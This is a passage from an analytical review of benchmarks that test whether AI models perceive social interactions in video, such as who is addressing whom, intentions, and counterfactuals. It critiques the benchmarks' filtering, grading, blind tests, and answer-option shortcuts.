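In a group conversation, the speaker, the person addressed and the person mentioned may be three different people, and these roles can change within seconds. *MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 40,417 questions about such roles, based on 4,260 clips averaging about 19 seconds.

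The benchmark's questions are built from existing annotations. More than three-quarters of the questions concern first-person video, filmed by a camera that someone wears. The annotations for this video come from *Talking to Me or Someone Else?* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the benchmark. It labels every frame with one of four states: the wearer is speaking, someone is speaking to the wearer, someone is speaking to another person, or nobody is clearly addressing anyone. The remaining questions concern social deduction games, in which some players hide their roles and the others try to expose them. *Modeling Multimodal Social Interactions* (2024) introduced three tasks for these games: identifying whom a player is addressing, whom a pronoun refers to, and whose name is missing from a sentence.

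The benchmark has 24 tasks at three levels. At the first level, the model has to identify the speaker. In one example, the marked line is "I just tend to go with who lies the most, that would be Player0", and the model has to match it to one of four players by voice, lip movements or the flow of the conversation. People rarely refer to themselves by name, so the wording suggests that the speaker isn't Player0. Ruling out that option raises the chance of a correct guess from one in four to one in three.

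The second level is identifying whom the speaker is addressing or mentioning. In "I think he is the robber", the model has to decide which player "he" is. If someone has just accused Player2, the transcript may be enough. Otherwise, the model may be able to tell from where the speaker is looking or pointing.

At the third level, the model has to recognise how these roles change. For instance, a woman in a first-person clip might talk to the man beside her and then turn to the camera wearer. The model chooses from 13 options, which are the 12 possible changes from one state to another and "no transition". Because the same person is speaking throughout, the model has to notice that she is now addressing someone else, and can't answer correctly just by detecting speech or recognising her voice.

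Twelve of the 24 tasks are "core" tasks, in which the model must name a specific person, state or change. Nine others have yes-or-no answers, and in the last three the model picks the best of four descriptions. Gemini-4-Argon had the highest average accuracy of the 21 models on the core tasks, at 66.35 per cent. The best open model, video-SALMONN 2 Pro 32B, reached 45.69 per cent.

Gemini averaged over 70 per cent at each of the first two levels, but 46.94 per cent at the third. When the wearer and another person took turns speaking, it recognised 59 to 65 per cent of the changes of speaker. It recognised 25 per cent of the changes when someone stopped addressing another person and turned to the wearer, and only 14 per cent when the speaker turned from the wearer to someone else. Gemini received one frame per second at low resolution, which may have hidden some of these changes.

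Gemini also answered that the wearer was participating in 101 of the 150 cases where they were not. Some of these errors may come from different definitions of "participating", because the benchmark counts the wearer as participating only while speaking or being spoken to. Someone who sits at a card table and listens to two other players could reasonably count as a participant.

Du and colleagues report no human baseline, so we don't know how far 66.35 per cent is from what people would score. Reviewers checked whether the given answer to every question fitted the clip, but that is easier than finding the answer. The researchers also report no blind test.

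*SocialOmni* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested speaker identification with a different set of 2,000 questions. Each has four options that combine a right or wrong speaker with right or wrong words. A model that understands the speech can rule out two options without looking at anyone, and then has an even chance of guessing correctly. The eleven models scored between 22 and 75 per cent. Only Qwen3-Omni and its reasoning version exceeded 50 per cent, so there is no evidence that the other nine linked the words to a speaker. The Gemini models received no sound, so their scores of 34 to 48 per cent are weak evidence of how well they would do with it. Ten of the eleven models did worse, by up to ten points, when the speaker was off screen, partly hidden or otherwise hard to identify.

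### What a small model learned from fine-tuning

Du and colleagues also trained four open models on 28,332 of their questions, adding a small number of new weights to each model and adjusting only those. D-ORCA-8B-0210, which has about eight billion parameters, rose from 37.59 to 62.95 per cent on the core tasks, close to Gemini's score.

| Core tasks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average over tasks |
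|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 70.74 | 74.47 | 46.94 | 66.35 |
| D-ORCA before training | 47.84 | 41.69 | 17.08 | 37.59 |
| D-ORCA after training | 63.11 | 60.75 | 66.40 | 62.95 |

Almost half of the gain comes from the three tasks at the third level, where D-ORCA overtook Gemini by almost 20 points. But D-ORCA's score on the yes-or-no questions at this level, such as whether the interaction changed, rose only from 60.53 to 61.84 per cent. If the model had become much better at perceiving changes, this score should have risen more. The yes-or-no questions include more of the difficult shifts from one addressee to another, which may explain part of the difference.

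The model also improved little at linking speech to people. On each of the two tasks that require matching a line to a particular player, it gained less than six points and remained more than 30 points behind Gemini. Together, these tasks account for less than one point of the 25-point rise in the average.

Some of the improvement may come from learning which answers are common. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by calculating accuracy separately for each correct answer and averaging the results. For example, if 90 of 100 clips contain no change, a model that always answers "no change" scores 90 per cent on accuracy but only 50 per cent on balanced accuracy. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B gained 30.75 points in accuracy from the training but only 2.60 in balanced accuracy, so it seems to have mostly learned which answers are common.

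D-ORCA learned more than that, as its balanced accuracy on the core tasks rose by about 18 points to 49 per cent, although Gemini's was 65.57 per cent. Part of this gain may have come from learning what the answer options mean. Before training, D-ORCA chose the correct one of the 13 transitions only 3.61 per cent of the time, less than half the rate expected from random guessing, so it may have misinterpreted the options as well as the clips.

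A model may also learn frequencies here that are wrong for everyday use. In the original first-person recordings, someone was speaking to the wearer in 11.49 per cent of usable frames. *Talking to Me or Someone Else?* raised this to 41.49 per cent by keeping all of these frames and dropping many others. This gives a model a higher proportion of these examples to learn from, but a wearable assistant that overestimated how often people address its wearer to this extent would probably respond to many remarks meant for someone else.

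Familiar people and places could also help a model. Du and colleagues made sure that no clip appears in both the training and the test questions, but they didn't keep all clips from the same recording together. A model can therefore be trained on one clip of a card game and tested on another, and it may already have learned a player's voice or who usually talks to whom. A stricter test would be easy to set up because the first-person data set already has a split by video, with 51 videos reserved for testing.

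Models may not need the video to answer the game questions. In *Multi-speaker Attention Alignment for Multimodal Social Interaction*, Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the three tasks that these questions build on. The table compares the accuracy of a model given only the transcript with that of a related model also given the video.

| | Person addressed | Pronoun | Missing name |
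|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 66.3 | 77.0 | 61.7 |
| Transcript and video | 63.3 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| Chance level | 21.0 | 23.2 | 23.7 |

The video helped little with any of the three tasks. Ouyang and colleagues think this is because the model doesn't connect a label like "speaker 2" with the right person in the picture. When they used the known position of each speaker to strengthen that connection inside the model, accuracy rose to 68.5, 78.6 and 66.0 per cent, only two to four points higher than with the transcript alone.

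Kim and Pavlakos added three-dimensional positions and movements to the dialogue, which raised accuracy from 63.6 to 76.7 per cent on one set of games but only from 72.4 to 74.7 per cent on another. The versions with and without these additions trained on the same games, so familiarity with the players' language can't easily explain the difference.

The same comparison would help show what D-ORCA learned. Du and colleagues could train one copy with the video and sound and another with only the questions and transcripts, then test both on recordings that neither has seen. If the copy without video and sound improved almost as much, most of the gain would come from familiarity with the questions and answers. A third copy, trained with sound but no video, would show how much of the rest comes from sound. Sound alone could help because the wearer's own voice is probably the loudest on the recording.

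Even a gain that depends on the pictures could come from recognising a kind of scene, such as a card game. Minimal pairs could rule this out. For example, an actor could say "I think you are lying" twice at the same table, once to the person on the left and once to the person on the right. If training improved the model's perception, the model should change its answer between the two versions more often than it did before training.

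## Inferring intentions and predicting what happens next

A model can identify who pushed whom without being able to infer why. *SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of short online videos, has questions about both visible actions and the purposes behind them. A sample question in the version published in 2026 asks what a child does with his hand, and the options include touching his lips and clapping. A viewer can answer this by pausing the clip. Another asks why an adult bends down slowly on finding a child hiding under a table. The adult may want to calm the child, start a game or look for something on the floor, and these would look much the same at first.

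In simulated animations, the designer sets each agent's goal, but the people in these videos left no record of theirs. The reference answer is therefore usually the purpose that annotators agree is most likely after watching the clip. As a result, a model can be marked wrong over a fine distinction. In one clip, a woman angrily says "do you understand?" to a boy who has bullied her son. According to Kong and colleagues, she means to teach him a lesson and warn him not to do it again. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that she wanted to discourage any defiance, which they count as wrong because a child so much younger could hardly defy her. Many viewers would probably accept either answer.

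Researchers could check a prediction by stopping a clip early and then watching the rest, but in SIV-Bench the answers to prediction questions also come from question writers and annotators. Counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different, can't be checked against the rest of the clip. One clip shows a mother and son dancing, and the question is what would change if one of them had more experience. The reference answer is that the more experienced dancer would lead and adapt. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the option that the less experienced one would hesitate and struggle to keep up. Kong and colleagues rule this out because the two are relaxed and get on well, which is a sensible guess, but the video can't confirm it.

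### How filtering shapes the scores

SIV-Bench has 2,792 TikTok and YouTube clips that last 32 seconds on average. Kong and colleagues gave each clip to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote about ten questions with answers under instructions to sound confident and avoid words like "might". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then wrote four wrong options for each question. The researchers threw out every question that these two models and Gemini 2.0 Pro all answered correctly. At least two annotators checked each remaining question, and the researchers kept the 3,096 on which the annotators independently agreed. The annotators also wrote 2,359 harder questions, for a total of 5,455.

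Both filters widen the gap between people and models. Removing questions that models find easy lowers the models' scores, and keeping only questions that people agree on raises the human baseline. The effect is strongest in a subset of 200 questions that Kong and colleagues chose because models made the most errors on them. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark scored 74.4 per cent on this subset, compared with 45.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 39 per cent for GPT-5.1. These scores don't measure how often the models misread ordinary scenes. The human score also means that new viewers disagreed with the answer key about a quarter of the time.

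Kong and colleagues also had models explain their answers to these questions, and measured how similar the explanations were to people's. For five of six models, explanations of correct answers were significantly more similar to people's than explanations of wrong ones. They take this as evidence that the models reach correct answers through human-like reasoning, but two explanations of the same option will tend to resemble each other however the model chose that option.

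### Which hidden states are hard

SIV-Bench has three groups of questions. The first covers what is visible, such as actions, facial expressions and clothing. The second covers hidden states, including intentions, emotions, attitudes and relationships. The third covers predictions, both factual and counterfactual. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the original videos.

| Model | Visible scene | Hidden states | Predictions | Overall |
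|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.07 | 54.30 | 60.45 | 61.65 |
| GPT-4o | 79.10 | 52.73 | 59.02 | 58.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.73 | 52.25 | 59.02 | 58.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.22 | 40.24 | 42.69 | 44.02 |

At least one of these numbers must be wrong. GPT-4o scores at least as high as Qwen2.5-VL-72B in every group but lower overall, which is impossible if both answered the same questions. An error of this size is far too small to explain the drop of about 30 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores from visible scenes to hidden states.

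The drop doesn't show that intentions are especially hard, though. Kong and colleagues report that models did moderately well on intentions and emotions, and worst on relationships. A relationship here means a lasting tie such as being siblings, not the relation between two people's goals. The benchmark has 14 relationships, grouped according to a theory by Alan Fiske:

| Fiske's type | Relationships in SIV-Bench |
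|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Couple, friends, siblings, parent and child, grandparent and child |
| Authority ranking | Boss and employee, coach and player, teacher and student, caregiver and recipient |
| Equality matching | Classmates, colleagues, teammates |
| Market pricing | Service, transactional |

The sample question about relationships lists all 14 relationship types as options, so a random guess would be right 7 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a question with five options. This alone would lower the score for hidden states. Many of the mistakes are also understandable. Models often mistook a boss and an employee for colleagues, or a coach and a player for teammates, and half a minute of video may not show who is in charge. Less understandably, models labelled two friends wearing different sports teams' uniforms as teammates, although different uniforms usually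 mean that people play against each other.

*Read the Room* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the hidden states more finely. Its benchmark, R3-Bench, uses YouTube clips such as adverts, short films and real-life scenes, with questions about events, beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly when given subtitles.

| | Events | Beliefs | Intentions | Emotions |
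|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.91 | 92.50 | 92.31 | 93.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.08 | 88.47 | 85.60 | 65.83 |
| GPT-4o | 89.77 | 80.69 | 79.78 | 61.01 |

Niu and colleagues conclude that mental states are much harder for models than events, citing GPT-4o's drop from 89.77 per cent on events to 72.44 on mental states overall. Most of that drop comes from emotions. GPT-4o scored only ten points lower on intentions than on events, and Gemini 2.5 Pro less than eight points lower. Emotions may be harder partly because several words can fit the same moment. Someone whose offered handshake goes unnoticed may be disappointed, embarrassed and resigned at once.

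The benchmarks differ in how much speech helps models. In SIV-Bench, adding subtitles for the dialogue made no significant difference overall. Muting the videos lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 1.4 per cent overall and by 2.4 per cent for hidden states, and removing the text already on screen also had a small effect. In R3-Bench, subtitles raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 80.79 to 86.34 per cent and that of a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, from 65.93 to 74.90. One possible reason for the difference is how SIV-Bench filtered its questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash had full video input when it wrote them, so the filtering would have removed any question that it and the other two models could answer from the dialogue.

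### Getting the whole story right

R3-Bench also tests whether a model can follow how one social event leads to another. In one example, a man holds out his hand to someone who doesn't notice. He then puts the hand on his own head, as if he had meant to do that all along. A third person sees through this and pats him on the shoulder. The man first intended to shake hands, then to hide that he had tried. A viewer who misses the attempted handshake won't understand why he touches his head or why the third person pats him on the shoulder.

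For each clip, experts wrote a chain of events and mental states and marked which caused which. GPT-4o turned each event and state into a question and wrote more questions about the causes and effects. The experts checked every question, leaving 4,840. A model gets credit for a chain only if it answers every question about it correctly.

| | Single questions | Whole chains |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.24 | 60.47 |
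| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.34 | 36.60 |
| GPT-4o | 82.64 | 25.36 |

Niu and colleagues see a paradox in the models' high accuracy and low consistency, and conclude that models lack a structured understanding of social interactions. But low chain scores are mostly what one should expect from the arithmetic. The reported percentages fit a total of 347 chains, or about 14 questions per chain. If GPT-4o's errors were spread at random, it would complete a chain of 14 questions with a probability of

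0.8264¹⁴ ≈ 0.07.

It completed 25 per cent, more than three times as many. The same calculation gives 13 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 32 per cent for people, who also did much better than that. The estimates are rough, because chains differ in length and short ones are easier to complete, but they suggest that the models' errors cluster in certain chains, as one would expect if a model understood some stories well and others badly.

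Counting contradictions would be a better test of consistency, because a model can fail the chain by getting two unrelated details wrong without contradicting itself. Niu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that A happened because of B, and then answers that B is not in the video.

They also trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 13,000 questions that GPT-4o had written about film clips, using scripts and descriptions. Its score on single questions rose from 74.90 to 88.74 per cent, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Its score on whole chains rose from 12.68 to 35.73 per cent. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test questions, so some of this gain may come from learning how GPT-4o phrases right and wrong answers.

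On a harder set of questions written by people, the trained model improved from 31.96 to 42.09 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.18 and humans 80.06. This set includes only questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro had got wrong, yet the same model later answered 35 to 39 per cent of them correctly, so some must have been included because of one unlucky answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially badly when what someone said contradicted what they did, scoring 48.2 per cent compared with 78.8 for humans.

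### Checking what would have happened

*SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) checks counterfactual answers against recordings of *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player's choices lead to different scenes. In one scene, a character can agree to send away a police helicopter or refuse. A model watches the version in which he agrees and has to say what would have happened if he had refused. Another recording shows the answer: the helicopter stays and a second character becomes more agitated. GPT-4o wrongly chose an option about the downwash from real police helicopters.

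The benchmark has 532 questions, each with six options and a clip that typically lasts about a minute and a half. The researchers could look up 56 per cent of the answers on screen or in the game's own chart of its branches. The rest required a short derivation from the same records. This table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven types of question.

| | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
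|---|---|---|---|---|
| A character's intention | 93.24 | 83.78 | 85.14 | 82.43 |
| What a character will do next | 88.46 | 66.67 | 74.36 | 71.79 |
| How a relationship changes | 89.36 | 82.98 | 55.32 | 52.13 |
| What caused an outcome | 86.32 | 70.53 | 55.79 | 58.95 |
| What another choice would have led to | 88.00 | 62.00 | 50.00 | 56.00 |

Intentions were the easiest type for all three models, and counterfactuals were the hardest of these five for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o. There are only 50 counterfactual questions, so Gemini's true score on them could be about 48 to 74 per cent. Huang and colleagues therefore pooled the types and found that six of the eight models they tested did significantly worse on causes and counterfactuals combined than on intentions, emotions and behaviour combined, but Gemini 3 Pro did not.

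The models also received different inputs. Gemini 3 Pro had the video with sound, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 32 silent stills, or about one every 2.7 seconds of a typical clip. That may explain much of Gemini's lead on relationships, because the game briefly displays a notice when a relationship changes. The researchers cut the clips to keep these notices, and a model that catches one doesn't need to judge the relationship.

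The game's record establishes the right answer only for the game. Its writers decided that the helicopter would upset the second character, and a real person might have reacted differently. People scored 88 per cent on the counterfactual questions, though, so the writers' choices mostly match what viewers expect. A model's training data may also have included online descriptions of the plot. Huang and colleagues replaced the characters' names in the text with neutral ones such as "Agent Alpha", but a model could still recognise the game from the footage.

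### Answers in the model's own words

SIV-Bench, R3-Bench and SocialReasonBench are all multiple-choice. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 questions about photos and videos that require free-form answers. Of these, 110 are social, such as who in a crowd around an ice-cream stand will be served next. GPT-6 Astra named a woman who was already being served. The reference answer is a bald man who looks as if he is about to order.

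Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 grades the answers. It receives the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and a list of one or more criteria, but not the photo or video. An answer must meet every criterion to count as correct, and there is no partial credit. Most models answered each question three times, and their score is the average share of correct attempts.

Grading by a model works well here because the criteria leave little room for judgement. When Guo and colleagues had models from two other companies regrade five models' answers, each pair of judges agreed on more than 95 per cent of the grades. Claude Opus 5 didn't favour its own answers. But no judge can catch a mistaken reference answer, because judges are instructed to treat that answer as true.

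Grading is much less reliable without a reference answer. In *Social Caption* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026), models described filmed interactions, and both people and models scored the descriptions out of 30. People gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions an average of 26.14, while all three model judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, gave them at least 29.96. When InternVL3-8B judged descriptions from seven small models, it rated its own highest, but people ranked them fourth. Mathur and colleagues conclude that model judges align well with people. Model and human ratings may agree on which descriptions are poor, but model scores this close to the maximum can't separate good descriptions from excellent ones.

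The next table shows results from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* for people and the six highest-scoring models, in per cent.

| | All questions | Social questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 46.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 40.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 39.8 | 35.8 |

Social questions were the lowest-scoring of four areas for 21 of the 25 models. The average score on them was 24.4 per cent, compared with 34.1 per cent in the other three areas, which cover time and causes, physical space, and abstract patterns. Part of the gap may come from the format, since three-quarters of the social questions use video, compared with 37 per cent of the others, and models scored 7.3 points lower on video than on photos. The format probably explains no more than about three points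 of the gap.

The gap between people and models is more informative here than in SIV-Bench or the harder part of R3-Bench, because the questions were chosen by human reviewers and not according to which ones particular models got wrong. Only 15 per cent of the questions passed three rounds of review, mostly because the others tested only basic vision or had debatable answers. This filtering raises the human score, but it also means that the models failed questions with fairly clear answers.

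Some of the answers are still debatable. One question asks who in a meeting is paying the least attention. The reference answer is a woman looking down, but GPT-6 Astra chose a man looking at the camera. The woman might be taking notes, and the man is not looking at the speaker. Guo and colleagues treat the results for beliefs, intentions and emotions as measuring agreement with their annotators, not the truth about the people shown.

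Many of the failures on these questions may happen before the model starts to infer an intention. Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 label the main cause of each wrong answer. It attributed 39 per cent to a missed cue and 22 per cent to a misidentified person, object or role, but only 23 per cent to a misread intention, feeling or relationship. Claude again worked from the text of the answers, so the labels are partly guesses, but another experiment supports them. When four models could zoom in, crop and look at the material again, their average score on questions about mental states rose from 32.4 to 48.5 per cent, which was still far below human performance.

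### What people want and what they can see

Knowing what someone can see often helps in predicting what they will do next. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See*, tested the two abilities separately and found that models were much better at inferring people's intentions than at working out what people can see. The paper later appeared in *ToM4AI 2025*, a collection of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025).

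The intention test has 100 pictures, most of them ambiguous everyday scenes. The viewpoint test adapts Jean Piaget's task in which children had to work out how a model of three mountains looked to someone on the other side. Gao and colleagues replaced the mountains with three or four cans and the other person with a doll. All 37 vision-language models scored above chance (25 per cent) on intentions, and GPT-4o came close to human performance. None scored above chance (29 per cent) on viewpoints. Larger models did better on intentions but not on viewpoints.

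Gao and colleagues suggest that a model can infer an intention from familiar associations, such as that someone holding an umbrella by the door is probably going out. To work out what the doll sees, it would have to build an internal representation of the scene and rotate it, which they think current designs may be unable to do. The models scored below chance, which suggests that they kept choosing their own view, as young children do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have trouble seeing the cans, but argue that this alone would produce scores close to chance.

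That argument doesn't rule out a problem with seeing. A model that can't tell which way the doll is facing may choose the one option that matches the picture, and would then also score below chance. This is plausible because the photos of the man at the table showed that even GPT-5.2 often can't tell where a head is pointing.

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) breaks the task into parts, testing 24 models on recognising that someone else has a different view, on mentally rotating things, and on doing both together. Most models did best at the first and worst at the combination. The LLaVA-OneVision models, for example, averaged 98.4 per cent on recognising another viewpoint but only 21.8 per cent on rotation. So a model can recognise that the doll has a different view and still fail to work out what the doll sees. Models that were better at rotation also tended to be better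 at the full task (correlation 0.75). This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation, but the same pattern would appear if some models were better at images in general.

It is unclear whether intentions are easier to infer than viewpoints. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* has about 50 free-form questions on each, taken from natural scenes. Guo and colleagues give separate scores on the two types of question for three models. At their highest settings, the models scored as follows, in per cent:

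| | Beliefs, intentions and emotions | Another viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35 | 38 |

There are too few questions for any of these differences to be reliable, but a gap as wide as the one Gao and colleagues found with GPT-4o would still be visible. Newer models may have become better at reasoning about viewpoints, but it seems at least as likely that the original gap came largely from the tests, which compared familiar social scenes with an unfamiliar arrangement of cans. The human baseline can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80 per cent of their participants got right.

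The two abilities are also hard to separate in practice. If Anna walks past Ben carrying a large box, she may look as if she is ignoring him when the box is blocking her view. A model that can't work out what she sees will also get her intention wrong.

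## Shortcuts that raise scores without social perception

A model can correctly answer a question about two people without perceiving their interaction. The wording of the options may give the answer away, or the setting may suggest it. Researchers expose such shortcuts by removing part of a test item or changing one feature, then checking whether the model's answers change as they should.

### Options that give away the answer

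Social-IQ, a benchmark from 2019, has about 6,000 questions on 1,015 videos of social situations. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and the right and wrong answers. In *DeSIQ*, Guo, Li and Haffari (2023) trained T5-small, a small language model, on only the answer options, without the videos or questions. On videos not in its training data, it picked the one right answer out of four every time. On Social-IQ 2.0, where almost all the questions are new, it was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

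To find out what the model had learned, the researchers swapped options between test questions. The table shows T5-small's percentage accuracy after each kind of swap.

| Change to the test items | Social-IQ | Social-IQ 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 63.35 |
| Wrong options replaced with wrong options from other questions | 99.97 | 59.66 |
| Right option replaced with a right one from another question | 100 | 62.36 |
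| Wrong options replaced with right ones from other questions | 25.03 | 24.72 |
| Right option replaced with a wrong one from another question | 23.76 | 23.72 |

Guo and colleagues replaced the right option with a right answer to a different question, so that none of the four options answered the question. The model still chose the option that someone had written as a right answer. Its performance fell to chance only when all four options had been written as right answers, or all four as wrong ones. The model had therefore learned what right answers in this dataset look like. Guo and colleagues don't identify the features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but one possibility is that people describe what they have seen differently from what they make up.

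The fix was to replace every wrong option with the right answer to another question, in both the training and test items. A model given only the options then scored between 28 and 36 per cent on four-option questions, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance.

But this repair creates a new shortcut, because the right answer to a different question often doesn't fit the one being asked. If the question is why a man looks sad, "Yes, they have known each other for years" can't be right, whatever happens in the video. In the first tests on the repaired data, T5-small gained little from seeing the question, but that version of the model processed the question and the options separately, which made them hard to compare. When Guo and colleagues joined them into one text, T5-small scored 62 per cent without the video on the repaired Social-IQ and 57 per cent on the repaired Social-IQ 2.0. ChatGPT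 scored 60 per cent on the repaired Social-IQ 2.0 without any training on the data. Adding the video raised T5-small's score by about ten points on two versions of the repaired data and lowered it by six points on a third, but each figure comes from a single training run.

The same repair affects models with and without video differently. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues, 2026) found that Social-IQ 2.0 questions in a benchmark called IntentBench had been altered to make the questions harder, with wrong options replaced by right answers to other questions about the same video. De Vries and colleagues undid the swaps in 1,264 questions and compared the two versions. Four small language models, working from the text alone, all chose the right answer in 39.2 per cent of the original questions and 42.4 per cent of the swapped ones.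 Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which received the video and sound, fell from 84.7 per cent on the original questions to 74.8 per cent on the swapped ones.

The likely reason is that the swapped-in options describe things that really happened in the video. A model with the video may choose them, while a language model without it can reject them because they don't answer the question. The repaired items are therefore not too easy for every model, but they reduce the advantage of having the video, which a test of perception should increase. The swaps also ruined some questions, for example by adding an option identical to the right answer.

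Wrong options work better if they answer the same question and would be right for a slightly different clip. Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, used this approach in NEST, a benchmark of 1,208 clips of about 12 seconds each, showing young children with caregivers or other children. For questions about how someone reacted, an annotator wrote a plausible reaction that didn't occur, and a vision-language model wrote two more. When models got these questions wrong, they chose the annotator's option 22 per cent of the time, less than the 33 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly across the three. If the models had been identifying right answers by their human writing style, they should have chosen the annotator's option more than 33 per cent of the time.

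### What a blind test can show

A blind test is the usual way to measure how much the wording reveals. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with four options each, and a model scores 40 per cent without the video and 55 per cent with it. If the model guesses at random whenever it can't determine the answer, it must get 20 answers from the text and guess the other 80, because a quarter of those guesses will be right, and 20 + 20 = 40. With the video, it must determine 40 answers and guess 60, because a quarter of 60 is 15, and 40 + 15 = 55. The video therefore doubles the number of answers the model can determine.

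The blind score shows only that a model can get some of the answers without perceiving anything. It doesn't show that 40 of the 55 correct answers came from the text, because half of those 40 were lucky guesses, and a model that can work out an answer from the wording may still use the video when it has one. The gain from the video may not come from social perception either, because the video also shows rooms, clothes and objects.

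A low blind score can be misleading too, since a model can learn to exploit the wording. De Vries and colleagues removed the broken questions from IntentBench, along with 616 that all four language models had answered correctly from the text. On the remaining questions, where guessing would score about 28 per cent, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 46.9 per cent blind. After the researchers trained it on similar questions and answers, still without video, it scored 62.0 per cent, almost as high as the original model's 63.2 per cent with video and sound. Training with video and sound raised the score to 69.5 per cent.

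Another test replaced the video with a caption that a different model had written without knowing the questions. After training on such captions, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 68.6 per cent, less than one point below its score with the video. This suggests that a general description is enough for most of these questions, or that this fairly small model can't extract much more from the video. The video is still relevant, because the captioning model had to process it.

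In some benchmarks, the questions reveal very little about the answers. On 1,017 questions about long first-person recordings in *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a language model that couldn't see the recordings scored 23.8 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Scores without the recordings will rarely be that low on social questions, because people's behaviour is partly predictable. If a child cries after someone has touched her toy, most people could guess why without seeing it happen. They would be using their knowledge of how people tend to behave, which is part of social understanding but not perception.

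NEST shows how much the blind score can vary within one benchmark. The table gives results for the best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on several types of four-option questions. The human scores come from five experts who answered a sample of the questions, only 36 of which were about causes.

| | People | With video | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the scene takes place | 90.6 | 94.9 | 71.0 |
| What two people are looking at | 88.7 | 91.7 | 48.3 |
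| What someone is doing at a given time | 95.3 | 67.3 | 31.6 |
| What caused a reaction | 86.1 | 76.7 | 60.5 |
| How someone reacted to an action | 94.0 | 58.3 | 42.3 |
| Average over all types | 87.5 | 76.0 | 44.1 |

Removing the video lowered the models' scores on NEST by 32 points on average, so the benchmark as a whole clearly tests more than language. But on questions about causes, Qwen3.5-27B kept more than two-thirds of its margin above chance without the video.

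One of the main findings in NEST is that models are better at naming the cause of a reaction than at saying how someone reacted. Huynh and colleagues suggest that this is because a reaction narrows down its possible causes, whereas an action could lead to many different reactions. The results without the video fit this explanation, but they also suggest that the difference has little to do with what models perceive, because the video helped about equally with both types of question. Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4 points higher on causes than on reactions with the video and 18.2 points higher without it. For GPT-5 mini, the gaps were 10.9 and 9.9 points.

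Researchers can test the role of sound in the same way. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the video with a transcript of the speech, scores fell by 28 points on average. When they added sound to the video, scores rose by only one point. Huang and colleagues provide a muted copy of every clip in SocialReasonBench for this kind of comparison.

### When the wording overrides the video

Mime should leave little room for shortcuts through language, because the performers don't speak and the objects are imaginary. In *MIMEQA*, Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues collected 101 mime videos and wrote 806 questions that models had to answer in their own words, so lucky guesses are rare. People answered 86 per cent correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.3 per cent with the video and 15.5 per cent without it. Four open models scored around 20 per cent with the video, only one to seven points higher than without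 it.

Some questions still contain clues to their answers. Questions about a whole video tend to include more context than questions about a single moment, and models did better on them in the blind test. On questions about social judgment, one open model, InternVL2.5, scored 43.7 per cent blind and 33.3 per cent with the video. There are few questions of this type, so the drop may be due to chance.

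In one sketch, surgeons make phone calls during an operation, leave a phone inside the patient and cause the operation to fail. When asked how the surgeons' actions align with their professionalism, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that they behaved professionally. Both the wording of the question and general knowledge about surgeons suggest this answer. If the sketch had shown competent surgeons, relying on these cues would have earned the model a point.

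Li and colleagues attribute 15.6 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors in a sample of 20 videos to the model being misled by the prompt's wording, and 40.2 per cent to it failing to recognise imaginary objects. Most models also scored higher on videos with signs or other visible text, though these videos may be easier in other ways. Adding the video's title to the prompt is a cleaner test of whether text helps, because the videos stay the same. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 20.1 to 24.3 per cent.

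### Questions that only seem to need the video

A blind test can't show whether a model has to follow the order of events. *DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the order matters. A person with dementia pushes away a caregiver's hand while getting dressed, and the push looks the same whether the person is startled or in pain. It probably comes from being startled if the caregiver has just grabbed the person's arm without warning, but it may come from pain if nothing happened beforehand.

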